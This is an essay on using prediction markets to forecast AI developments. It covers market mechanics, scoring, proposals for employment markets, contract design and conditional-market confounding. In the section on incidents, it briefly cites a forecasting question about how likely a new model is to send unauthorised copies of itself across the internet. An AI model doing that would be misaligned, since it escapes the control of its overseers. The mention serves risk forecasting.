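# Prediction markets as public information about advanced AI

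## The case for markets on AI questions

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election, whether inflation will pass 3%, or which company will have the leading AI model at the end of the year. The price of a contract is a running estimate of the event's probability. For decades these markets were mostly small academic ventures. In the 2020s two companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, turned them into a large business. WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center analysis which found that the companies' monthly trading more than doubled between May and July 2026, to $53 billion, and that much of the increase came from sport.

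Some economists and AI-safety writers want to use prediction markets to forecast developments in artificial intelligence. They argue that experts disagree so widely about where AI is heading, and about how it will affect jobs and wages, that governments and the public would benefit from having a market price to consult.

### One contract from first trade to payout

Traders in a prediction market buy and sell event contracts, each of which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A hypothetical contract could pay $1 if the next annual estimate from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) puts employment of customer-service representatives at least 5% below the year before.

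A call-centre manager who has watched her firm replace staff with chatbots offers 30 cents each for 100 of these contracts. An economist who expects most firms to move slowly takes the other side. She pays $30, he puts up $70, and the exchange holds the $100 until the BLS publishes. The implied probability, or the chance of the event read off the price, is 30%.

That reading depends on traders having an incentive to correct a wrong price. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 45% expects to get back 45 cents, on average, for every 30 cents spent. So they have a reason to buy until the price reaches 45 cents, and their buying pushes it up toward that level. In a FAQ on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that either the market is at least as accurate over time as the best expert, or you can get rich by betting on that expert's opinion.

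After the first trade other people leave standing offers, and the list of these is the order book:

| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 200 contracts at 28¢ | 150 contracts at 32¢ |
| 300 contracts at 27¢ | 250 contracts at 35¢ |
| 1,000 contracts at 25¢ | 600 contracts at 40¢ |

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, here 4 cents. Analysts usually take the midpoint, 30 cents, as the implied probability. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes this convention in Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026).

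Suppose someone wants 400 contracts at once. She buys 150 at 32 cents ($48) and 250 at 35 cents ($87.50), for a total of $135.50. This uses up the two cheapest offers, so the next contract costs 40 cents and the midpoint rises from 30 to 34 cents. Another $240 would buy every remaining contract on offer. This market has little liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price much. A market maker, a person or program that stands ready to buy and sell, would add liquidity.

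Trading volume is the amount traded over a period, and it can be high even when the order book is thin. If two people pass the same 100 contracts back and forth fifty times, they generate 5,000 contracts of volume, but the book may be as thin afterwards as it was before. So millions of dollars in trading volume on a question is weak evidence that its current price would be hard to move.

Some months later two large companies announce call-centre closures, and the price rises to 60 cents. The manager sells her 100 contracts to an investment analyst for $60 and makes a $30 profit, long before anyone knows the outcome. Then the BLS reports a fall of 6%. The exchange rules that the event has happened, a decision known as resolution, and pays the analyst $100. He has gained $40, and the economist has lost his $70. Before fees, the gains and losses add up to zero. People who bring knowledge to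 a market can therefore earn money only from traders who know less, or from an outsider who pays for the information.

### Real money, play money and scores

Most trading on the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket is not about public policy. Schwarz puts sport at roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume, and finds that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's.

Manifold runs on play money, and its users write their own questions, so it covers AI in far more detail. Its market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists many events, and at one point traders gave a 94% chance that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would go public that year. Play money does motivate some people. As a test, Alexander spent 200 units of it to raise the probability on a market about whether Manifold's founder, Austin Chen, would face a felony charge. The probability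 rose from 5% to 95%, and other users brought it back to 5% within an hour.

Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter probabilities, and the site combines them into what Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as a "wisdom of crowds" aggregate. Each forecaster builds up a record of scores, and the site sometimes runs forecasting tournaments with prizes for the best scores. Forecasters tie up no capital, which helps with questions that are decades from an answer, but someone with unusual knowledge cannot stake a large sum on it and profit in proportion.

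### Calibration and the Brier score

Both kinds of platform publish probabilities, and the same two measures apply to either. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the events that a forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% should happen. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Here are five forecasts:

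| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.59, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.118. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who answered 40% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, since two of the five events happened, but would still have scored 0.24 because those answers didn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the particular case.

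The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they really think, even on a site without trading. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

Five forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, and one can't measure it at all. In August 2026 Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic primary for the US Senate after Kalshi's traders had given her a 5% chance. The squared difference between that forecast and the outcome is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1. But as HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) points out, a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and only a long run of such cases could show whether the traders were wrong.

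### From the price of tin to the odds on a theory

The idea that a price can carry knowledge is older than any of these platforms. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) observed that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals, and that much of it is knowledge of local circumstances that no statistical office could collect. In his example, if a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal, the price rises and users everywhere economise, and hardly any of them need to know which happened. The call-centre manager above holds this kind of local knowledge.

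Manufacturers buy tin because they need it, so its price conveys information as a by-product of trade that would happen anyway. But hardly anyone needs a contract on customer-service employment, so somebody has to give people a reason to trade it.

In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), Robin Hanson argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story to their peers, when the public wants them to be right. He wrote that when a scientific question starts to matter for policy, the media turn to the researchers most prone to exaggeration, which obscures any honest consensus. He proposed "idea futures", betting markets on disputed scientific questions, with odds that newspapers could print the way they print share prices.

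Hanson also showed how such a market could pay for research. In his hypothetical example, a foundation wants to know the mass of the neutrino and spends millions subsidising bets on the answer. The market price implies a 4% chance that the mass exceeds a certain value. A private laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and learns that the chance is at most 0.1%. It keeps the result secret while it bets against a high mass, which lowers the price to 2.5%, and then publishes. As other physicists are persuaded, the price drops to 0.7%, and the laboratory sells its bets for a gain of $400,000. The foundation gets its answer without having to choose the researchers or the method. Hanson admits that if the laboratory had failed to convince anyone, it would have had to quit at a loss or wait, perhaps for years.

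Economists later tied the idea to the theory of efficient markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) wrote in *Prediction Markets* that no combination of polls and other information could improve on the price in an efficient prediction market, and that a market can be efficient even if some traders are irrational. In *The Promise of Prediction Markets*, Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues (2008), twenty-two scholars in all, asked US regulators to allow small experimental markets. Their best evidence came from the Iowa Electronic Markets, an exchange run by professors at the University of Iowa. In the last week before the presidential elections of 1988 to 2000, its prices missed the candidates' vote shares by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls.

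That is a real advantage over a serious rival, but it came on a question with a fixed date, an official count and frequent public polls. AI questions seldom have all three. The markets that arrived also look little like the ones the signatories asked for. The signatories had in mind something like a $2,000 yearly cap on each participant's deposits and presumed that sports contracts would not qualify.

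### The argument applied to AI

The fullest argument for markets on AI questions is *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, published in May 2026 in Justified Posteriors (Empiricrafting on the web), a newsletter by the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell. Fradkin, of Boston University, and Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), have since asked for $250,000 to study over four months whether the markets are feasible. Their request, *Well-capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, is on the crowdfunding site Manifund. They expect the full project to cost about $10 million.

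The case for markets on AI questions begins with disagreement about AI's economic effects. Some forecasters expect AI systems to outperform most human workers soon and to displace office staff first. Many economists expect slow adoption because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from new tools. An FRI survey found that AI experts tend to forecast higher growth than economists, and that forecasts varied widely overall. Formal models do not settle this disagreement. GATE, a model of AI and the economy from the research group Epoch, produces qualitatively different futures depending on a few parameters whose true values are unknown.

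Some of this disagreement is healthy, but the deeper problem raised in the proposal is that hardly anyone has a financial reason to work out which industries will change and in what year, which occupations will shrink, and what will happen to pay in the ones that remain. FRI paid its economists to take part, but they lost nothing by being wrong. The proposal also describes the incentives in Metaculus contests as small. A Metaculus employee objected in the comments that the site's tournament on labour automation has a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and a team of paid professional forecasters. The correction is fair, though $35,000 is little for a subject this size. It would cover about four months of the three-year experiment in Hanson's story.

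Meanwhile, students choose what to study and firms choose whom to hire without knowing which jobs will last. Retraining a displaced bookkeeper takes years, and its value depends on which jobs still exist when it ends. Extended unemployment benefits make more sense if displaced workers are between jobs than if their occupation is disappearing. The economists in the FRI survey favoured retraining above every other policy response, but a ministry designing a retraining programme would need forecasts by occupation, which it cannot now get.

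The case for markets also rests on the premise that staff at AI laboratories see results and plans before the public does. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short LessWrong note by the user strawberry calm, starts from this premise. It argues that markets draw out insiders' private information as well as gathering what is already public, so they could keep citizens and policymakers aware of what is happening inside the laboratories. As precedent, it cites "big political decisions based on movements in prediction markets", giving the example of Joe Biden's replacement as the Democratic candidate in 2024. It offers no evidence that market movements caused that decision, and there was also pressure from party leaders, donors and polls to replace him at the time.

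Together, these premises imply that a market would pay people to find things out, as the neutrino bets did, give those with private knowledge a reason to trade on it where others can see the effect, and leave everyone with one number to refer to. Alexander calls this last property being "canonical" and derives it from arbitrage. If a Republican exchange priced a Democratic victory at 10 cents and a Democratic exchange priced a Republican victory at 10 cents, anyone could buy both for 20 cents and collect $1 whichever party won. Traders doing so would pull the two prices together, whereas rival experts are under no such pressure to converge.

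The note acknowledges several risks of this kind of transparency. Some information about AI systems is dangerous to release. People may also behave worse if they expect a leak; a laboratory might, for instance, tell fewer of its own staff about a worrying result. Laboratory employees, with better information and better AI tools for trading, could take money from everyone else and concentrate wealth further. The note also raises the question of how such markets can work at all when traders see a real chance of human extinction, seizure of their assets or extreme interest rates.

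Supporters of AI markets do not all want the same kind of market. Insider participation is much of the reason strawberry calm favors them. Fradkin and Karger, who want forecasts of the economy, mention possibly excluding employees of frontier AI companies. Barring these employees would make the market fairer to outsiders but would remove most of its value as a source of information about what is happening inside the laboratories.

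A more basic doubt is whether better forecasts lead to better outcomes. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*, asked why improved prediction should serve humanity's long-term interests more than the short-term plans of whoever most needs the information. An AI developer can read a public price as easily as a regulator can. The most plausible answer is that developers already know much of what the price would reveal, so publishing it helps outsiders more. This answer works for markets on what is happening inside laboratories, but less well for markets on employment, where developers have no obvious head start.

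### What the argument needs

Nobody has built these markets yet, even though their prices would be useful. According to the proposal, this is because people trade either to speculate or to insure themselves. Firms have so far shown little interest in insuring against AI's effects on labour, and speculators avoid a market with no other traders. Demand for insurance would also distort prices. A call-centre worker might sensibly pay 40 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying $1, because it pays when she is likely to lose her job, and enough buyers like her would keep the price above the true probability.

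A working market would first need a useful question. Schwarz found dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $25 million in trading volume, and judged them too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" covers a few days and relies on Arena, a site that ranks AI models by users' votes.

The contract would also need a clear resolution. The proposal's example of a hopeless contract is whether AI will have "caused" sales of Cheerios to double by 2030, since nobody can observe the cause. A contract on a BLS employment figure would be easy to resolve because the figure is public, but it would no longer be directly about AI.

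Without enough liquidity, pricing errors persist. Alexander once found a market on the exchange Futuur that gave humans a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2024. It held about $100, so correcting it would have tied up his money for a year to earn about $33. He estimated that correcting a persistent lean towards conservatives on PredictIt, which capped bets at $850, would take around $85,000. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets, which opened in 2021, averaged $8,000 in volume. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a threshold in late December, a week before the Omicron variant hit, and they did. Thin markets also tend to stay thin because traders avoid them. The proposal's remedy is sponsorship, in which someone who wants the information funds payments to those who improve the market's liquidity.

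Money in a market does not guarantee that any of its traders are informed. Fradkin and Karger say their project could fail if traders cannot build models that improve on existing forecasts. The market also cannot consist only of experts, because one trader's gain is another's loss. Wolfers and Zitzewitz included how to attract uninformed traders among five open questions about prediction markets, in a volume edited by Hahn and Tetlock.

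Prediction markets work only if the payoff matters to the people trading. If shares return 5% a year, traders earn more by holding shares than by correcting a 4% error in a contract that pays out in a year, and larger errors can go uncorrected when the payout is further away. A contract on human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings if it happened.

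Finally, people have to pay attention to the forecasts. In a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discussed a market with $6 million in it that put the chance of Iran's supreme leader losing power by the end of the month at 20%. He thought the price was probably as accurate as existing knowledge allowed, but noted that articles about the protests in Iran did not mention it. He wrote that large, liquid markets on world events had arrived, and "I don't feel revolutionized." The essay *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* argues that a public forecast has to be prominent, with reasoning strong enough to persuade people with a lot staked on the opposite view. Accuracy alone has not achieved this. Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, says the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional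 impact".

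## Choosing a question whose answer would change a decision

### What people bet on now

Exchanges list what their customers want to trade, and few of those questions would help anyone else. Schwarz tried to count the useful ones for his essay in Asterisk. He took every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026 and a sample of older ones from Kalshi, about 194,000 in total. He removed categories that he thought could never be useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment, weather and share prices, which left 13,500. Then he used his company's software to sort the rest into five kinds of benefit, adjusting the criteria until the results looked right to him. He counted 6,797 markets as useful, about 3.5% of the original set.

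| Benefit | Example | Markets | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known risks | Will a US bank fail by 31 January? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Planning around policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Interpreting news | Does closing the Strait of Hormuz make a US recession more likely? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Checking leaders' claims | Will Trump strike Iran's nuclear sites, as he said he might? | 184 | $173 million |
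| Producing new information | Which laboratory will have the top AI model on a given date? | Dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Even these totals overstate the useful trading. US interest rates, which futures markets and professional economists already forecast, account for 85% of the volume in the news category. Speculation about the Jeffrey Epstein files makes up two-thirds of the volume on leaders' claims. The count also depends heavily on one forecaster's judgement. Schwarz left out election results, for example, because polls already give good odds and he couldn't see who would act differently if the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate were 45% rather than 41%.

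Schwarz makes a similar complaint about the AI markets, since a firm may have to keep its AI supplier for much longer than the few days that some of these markets cover. He also suspects that many short-dated markets only make public what insiders already know, and he takes a long horizon as one sign that a market is producing new information.

Other counts of AI trading are higher, partly because they include more. PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets*, an aggregator's page with prices from March 2026, lists 550 markets with $79.1 million in volume, but some of those are bets on takeovers and on whether Nvidia will be the world's largest company. Schwarz must also have filtered or counted differently, because the volume of a single Polymarket event can exceed his total. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January*, a copy of the exchange's listing, gives a volume of $29.0 million,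 about a quarter of it on whether Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, would win. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of February* gives $22.5 million.

Traders were still betting on the same question in mid-October 2026, when they gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best model, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, according to the Taiwanese reporter 吳 (2026), in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*. By the end of the month, much of the interest had moved to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reported more than a dozen Polymarket markets on the sale, while Kalshi's customers were betting on which bank would lead it. Trading on the sale across the two exchanges had reached tens of millions of dollars.

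Questions about policy and the longer term attract much less. The table below adds a figure for a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That figure comes from the AI listings of Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. The table's figures come from different months of 2026, so only the large differences between them mean much.

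| Question | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best AI model at the end of January? | $29.0 million | Accrue |
| Will there be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025? | $7.5 million | PredictMarketCap |
| When will Anthropic go public? | $6 million | The Korea Times |
| When will OpenAI achieve AGI? | $507,000 | Solflare |
| Will AI regulation pass before 2027? | $33,000 | PredictMarketCap |

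For comparison, The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026) reported that bettors had wagered more than $1.48 billion on November's US elections.

In *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz told Collier that the easiest step for the exchanges would be to write better questions, since some interesting ones have drawn plenty of money and pleased both the bettors and the exchange. The layoffs market supports his view, which is encouraging for anyone who wants markets on employment. The regulation market is a reason for caution, because it attracted almost nobody even though its question matters a great deal.

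### Testing whether a forecast is worth having

Schwarz considers a question good if a skilled forecaster keeps changing her estimate as she researches it. Most questions fail this test because good forecasters all reach the same answer after half an hour of reading. Research is worthwhile on the questions that pass, but a sponsor also needs to know whether anyone would act differently if the answer changed.

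Suppose a state labour department can open a retraining centre ahead of a possible wave of layoffs. The centre costs $10 million and would prevent a $40 million loss to the state if the layoffs come. If the probability of layoffs is p, the expected loss without the centre is $40p million. This exceeds the cost of the centre when p is above 25%, so the department should open it then.

The department's current estimate is 20%. Waiting has an expected loss of $8 million and opening costs $10 million, so it waits. Now suppose that a market on the layoffs will settle at one of two prices before the department has to decide:

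| Price | Chance of that price | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/4 | Open the centre | $10 million |
| 10% | 3/4 | Wait | $4 million |

The two prices average 20%, as they should if the department's current estimate is sound. The expected loss is now a quarter of $10 million plus three-quarters of $4 million, or $5.5 million. The market saves the department $2.5 million on average, which is the most the department should pay for it. Perfect foresight would be worth $6 million, because the department would spend $10 million in the one case in five where layoffs were coming and nothing otherwise.

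By contrast, a market whose price will only ever move between 15% and 24% is worth nothing to the department, however accurate the prices are, because the department would wait at any price in that range and its expected loss would stay at $8 million. A market whose price might barely cross the threshold is worth little more. If the price had a one-in-four chance of reaching 26% and otherwise fell to 18%, the department would open the centre at 26% and save $0.4 million compared with waiting. Averaged over both outcomes, the saving would be $100,000.

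A sponsor can apply this test without exact figures. It has to find someone with a choice to make, ask at what probability that person would switch, and judge whether the price could reach that level before the choice is due. Kalshi's weekly AI ranking fails the test for most firms because no plausible movement in a week would justify changing supplier. A public market has an advantage over a private forecast because its readers have different thresholds. For example, a college that would close a course if the chance of layoffs rose above 20% could use the market that was no use to the labour department.

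The answer can also depend on whose decisions the sponsor has in mind. In the 2022 post *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work*, a researcher working on how to make AI systems do what people intend complained that nearly every AI market was about when some capability would arrive. Those dates hardly affected the researcher's daily choices. It would have been more useful to know which recent papers would still look correct in two years, or whether somebody else would prove a certain conjecture if the researcher left it alone. The post suggested that researchers promise to rate various lines of work a few years later and let people bet on the ratings. A Manifold employee replied that markets on dates could make it common knowledge that AI was advancing fast. The researcher doubted this, because most people neither trust prediction markets nor pay attention to them.

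A market on when AI will reach a given level of capability can be useless for choosing a research project but still help a government decide how soon it needs a regulator.

### Jobs, capabilities, incidents and laws

In 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of possible questions. *AI safety forecasting questions* rates each one with up to three stars for importance and sorts the three-star questions partly by whether anyone could establish the answer. Some important questions suit a forecasting tournament, such as how much computing power the largest training run will use. Others may never have an agreed answer, such as how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from the first model trained with ten times the computing power of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. Many easily checked questions got a single star, including when an AI would first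 win the world championship of the board game Diplomacy. A sponsor who picks questions because they are easy to check will therefore tend to pick unimportant ones.

Questions about employment best combine importance with answers that can be checked. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes contracts on employment and wages in each US occupation one, two and five years ahead. The figures would come from the BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which cover about 830 occupations nationally, by state and by metropolitan area.

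These contracts would not isolate the effect of AI, but many users don't need them to. A student deciding whether to train as a bookkeeper needs to know whether the jobs will exist, whatever the reason. The different horizons would also show a ministry whether traders expected a fall in jobs to be temporary, which would help it choose between longer unemployment benefits and retraining. Only someone choosing a measure aimed at AI, such as a tax on its use, needs to know how much of the fall AI caused.

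Covering employment and wages for 830 occupations at three horizons would take 4,980 contracts, even without a breakdown by state. Fradkin and Karger's entire $10 million would provide only about $2,000 for each. A sponsor would do better to choose a dozen occupations that many people are now training for and whose future is in doubt. For broader coverage, Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub already publishes forecasts by occupation without needing traders.

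The proposal also calls for contracts on what AI systems can do. Some would use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, such as ARC-AGI-3. Others would use practical thresholds, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which a machine passes if it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. These contracts would be useful alongside the employment contracts. If traders expected rapid technical progress but little change in employment, a policymaker could infer that they expected firms to adopt AI slowly. However, benchmarks become outdated quickly. Once the leading models score near the maximum, traders have almost nothing left to forecast, so a five-year contract needs a threshold far beyond what current models can reach.

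Incidents matter to insurers, regulators and anyone deciding whether to give an AI system access to a hospital or a power grid. One example from the 2023 list is the question of how likely a new model is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. But the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look and whether they have to report what they find. A rule requiring companies to disclose incidents could raise the count while making the systems safer.

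Traders are also unlikely to be the first to notice a new danger. Asterisk presents evidence that the media use markets to follow a conflict already in the news, but Schwarz found no case of a market breaking the story. He first called this benefit "early warning", but renamed it after his editors pointed out that a public market attracts enough traders only once the subject is well known.

Questions about laws need to be much more specific than those now on offer. Quiver Quantitative describes a Kalshi contract, priced at 6%, that would pay if any bill regulating AI became law by the end of 2025, whether it banned AI systems or limited how companies could train or use them. A narrow rule about one use of AI would count the same as a licensing system for every large model, so a company could not plan around the answer. Schwarz's favourite policy markets are the 196 on tariffs, with $144 million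 in volume, because they concern particular tariffs at particular levels and an importer can act on them. An equivalent AI market would specify the legal requirement, the size of model it applied to and the date it took effect.

### Breaking a broad worry into indicators

Most people who worry about AI don't worry about one statistic. Someone may fear that AI will displace office workers faster than institutions can help them. That is too vague to trade, but a sponsor could replace it with several contracts:

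| Contract | Who could use it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of customer-service representatives falls 20% in two years | Retraining agencies | Firms may cut hours and keep the staff |
| The median bookkeeper's wage falls over two years | Students and colleges | The median can rise if firms dismiss their lowest-paid staff |
| An AI model passes a stated test of office tasks within a year | Employers planning recruitment | Firms may take years to adopt a model that passes |
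| Congress extends unemployment benefits for office workers within two years | State benefit offices | States may act on their own |

Each contract has a plausible user, unlike the original worry. The drawback is that the worry can come true while most of the contracts pay nothing, and a recession could make several of them pay even if AI played no part.

Separate prices also don't show how likely the events are to happen together. Suppose three of the contracts each trade at 30 cents. If the events were independent, the chance of all three happening would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they always happened together, it would be 30%, and if some of them ruled each other out, it would be zero. The prices are consistent with all of these cases, and the fear of a sudden collapse in office work is mostly a fear that everything happens at once. A sponsor can add a contract that pays only if all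 three events occur, but must then fund another market.

The alternative is to ask a question closer to the original worry and accept that it will take more work to settle. The 2023 list defines automation of labour by taking all the work that people did in 2023 and asking how many fewer hours they would need in a later year to produce the same things or close substitutes. Customers ordering at a screen instead of from a waiter would count. This definition is much closer to what people mean by automation than any BLS series is, but the list acknowledges that settling such a question might take a small research project.

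### Markets on what a policy would do

A legislator deciding on an AI law needs to know what difference the law would make. Economists and forecasters have suggested conditional markets for estimating this. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a serious AI incident next year, and the exchange cancels the trades and returns the money if the law doesn't pass. In a second market, trades count only if the law fails.

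Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* show how to get the same prices from simpler contracts. One contract pays $1 if the law passes, and another pays $1 if the law passes and there is an incident. At prices of 50 cents and 12.5 cents, the chance of an incident if the law passes is 12.5 divided by 50, or 25%.

It is tempting to treat the gap between the two conditional prices as the effect of the law. This can be badly wrong even when every trader is well informed. Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, with equal chances. Legislators can see some signs of it, so the law passes with probability 80% if the danger is high and 20% if it is low. The law reduces the risk of an incident in both cases:

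| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the danger is high | 30% | 40% |
| Risk if the danger is low | 5% | 10% |
| Conditional market price | 25% | 16% |

The law reduces the risk by 7.5 percentage points, but the market prices make it appear to add nine. If the legislature voted without regard to the danger, the average risk would be 17.5% with the law and 25% without it. The market prices differ from these averages because the vote reveals information about the danger. If the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the danger is high, so the risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%. If it fails, there is only a 20% chance that the danger is high, so the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

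The traders in this example have made no mistake. An insurer setting premiums after the vote should use 25% and 16%, because the vote is evidence about the danger. But a legislator who used the same numbers to decide how to vote would reject a law that works.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, illustrated the problem with a play-money market. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and prices on related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. A no-fly zone might well cause escalation, but declaring one would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, compared the problem to confounding in epidemiology, where a common cause makes two things appear together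 although neither affects the other.

Hanson has proposed letting conditional markets choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. Dynomight's later post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that this doesn't solve the problem, even though the decision would then depend only on the prices. Its example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a market, and the coin with the higher price when the markets close gets flipped. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and traders in the other market get their money back.

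Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. Other people may find out whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they push its price up and the trader collects $1. If it always lands tails, they push its price down, the market is voided, and the trader gets a refund instead of losing her money.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this in general. Two traders might agree about everything except what would happen if the market rejected the policy. The exchange cancels all bets in that case, so their disagreement never affects what either would be paid. They should bid the same amount even though they disagree about how well the policy would work, so the price cannot reflect both their beliefs.

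A commenter on the post objected that the distortion weakens as a policy becomes likely to be chosen. A trader who expects a bad policy to go ahead can no longer count on a refund, and so has a reason to sell. On this view, the prices of unlikely policies are unreliable, but the market may still rank the best policy first. Dynomight answered that the two-coin example shows the ranking can be wrong too.

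Hanson accepts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the coin markets give biased prices. He attributes this to "decision selection bias", which he says he has discussed since 1999. It arises when new information appears after traders set a price, and someone then uses that information to decide. He proposes letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade freely, and having the decision-makers announce the timing just before they decide, so that traders need not worry about later news. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organisers can hold a market before each possible date and include waiting as one of the options.

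The remedy works in the AI example. If traders knew the danger was high, the prices would be 30% with the law and 40% without it. If they knew it was low, the prices would be 5% and 10%. Either way, the gap would have the right sign. Hanson's conditions are realistic for a company board that votes on a fixed day. They suit AI legislation less well, because a bill can take months, incidents in that time may change both the danger and the votes, and legislators may get secret briefings that traders never see. A price read on the eve of the vote would be better than one read in the spring, but it could still mislead if the law passes because of something in a briefing.

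Randomisation avoids this problem because a coin toss is unrelated to the danger. In the example, it would produce prices of 17.5% and 25%, which are the true averages. Nobody wants a legislature to decide by coin toss, so Dynomight suggests doing it rarely. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On any number from 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the prices as a guide. On a 20, the bets count and a coin toss determines the decision. The decision-maker has to be truly committed to following the coin toss, because traders won't bother with a market that never pays out.

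Making one decision in twenty at random could do real harm with a national AI law, so this method is much easier to use for small schemes that a government can repeat. A labour ministry with a hundred proposals for retraining trials could open a market on the result of each, fund five at random and pay the traders on those five. It could then use the prices of the other ninety-five to choose which further trials to run.

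For a single large decision, Dynomight discusses another of Hanson's ideas, a market in which bets stand only if the vote is extremely close. Whether a bill passes or fails by one vote is nearly random, so the result reveals little about the underlying danger. The market would return everyone's money after most votes, and its price would apply only to laws that passed narrowly. Such a law might face an early repeal, and companies might put less effort into complying with it than with one that had broad support.

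## Writing the contract and settling it

After a sponsor chooses a question, somebody has to write down exactly what will count as a yes. Traders bet on that wording, even if it differs from what the sponsor meant. An appendix to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* sets four requirements for a workable contract.

- **Verifiability.** Anyone can check the outcome objectively, for example by reading a published number.
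- **Stability.** The data series keeps appearing, measured the same way, for the life of the contract. Niche or proprietary statistics fail this test, and so does anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure.
- **Robustness to gaming.** No trader can move the result. Someone with a few million dollars could distort the sales of one product or the headcount of a small firm, but not national employment in a large occupation.
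- **Attention.** Enough people care about the question to trade it.

The AI contracts that attract the most money are easy to check and get plenty of attention. They are much weaker on stability and resistance to gaming, because they depend on Arena, a privately run website.

### How "best AI model" becomes a number

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Contrary Research, Arena had collected over 3.5 million votes on more than 400 models by September 2025.

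Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single strength and assumes that the gap between two models' strengths determines how often voters prefer one to the other. A model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them.

DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) reports that Google held the top three places in the ranking on 24 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,539 points, Argon 1,528 and Neon 1,523. With an 11-point lead, Carbon should beat Argon in about 51.6% of votes. If the ranking held, a contract on Carbon would pay $1 and one on Argon would pay nothing. A contract can therefore trade near 100 cents even when its model is only slightly better than the next one.

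The two exchanges read this leaderboard differently. Polymarket's contracts name companies, so a bet on Google wins if any eligible Google model finishes first. Kalshi's name particular models and may leave some out. The results for recent months of 2026 show the consequence:

| Month | Winning model on Kalshi | Winning company on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| July | None of those listed | Anthropic |
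| August | Claude Opus 5 (max) | Anthropic |
| September | None of those listed | Anthropic |
| October | None of those listed | Google |

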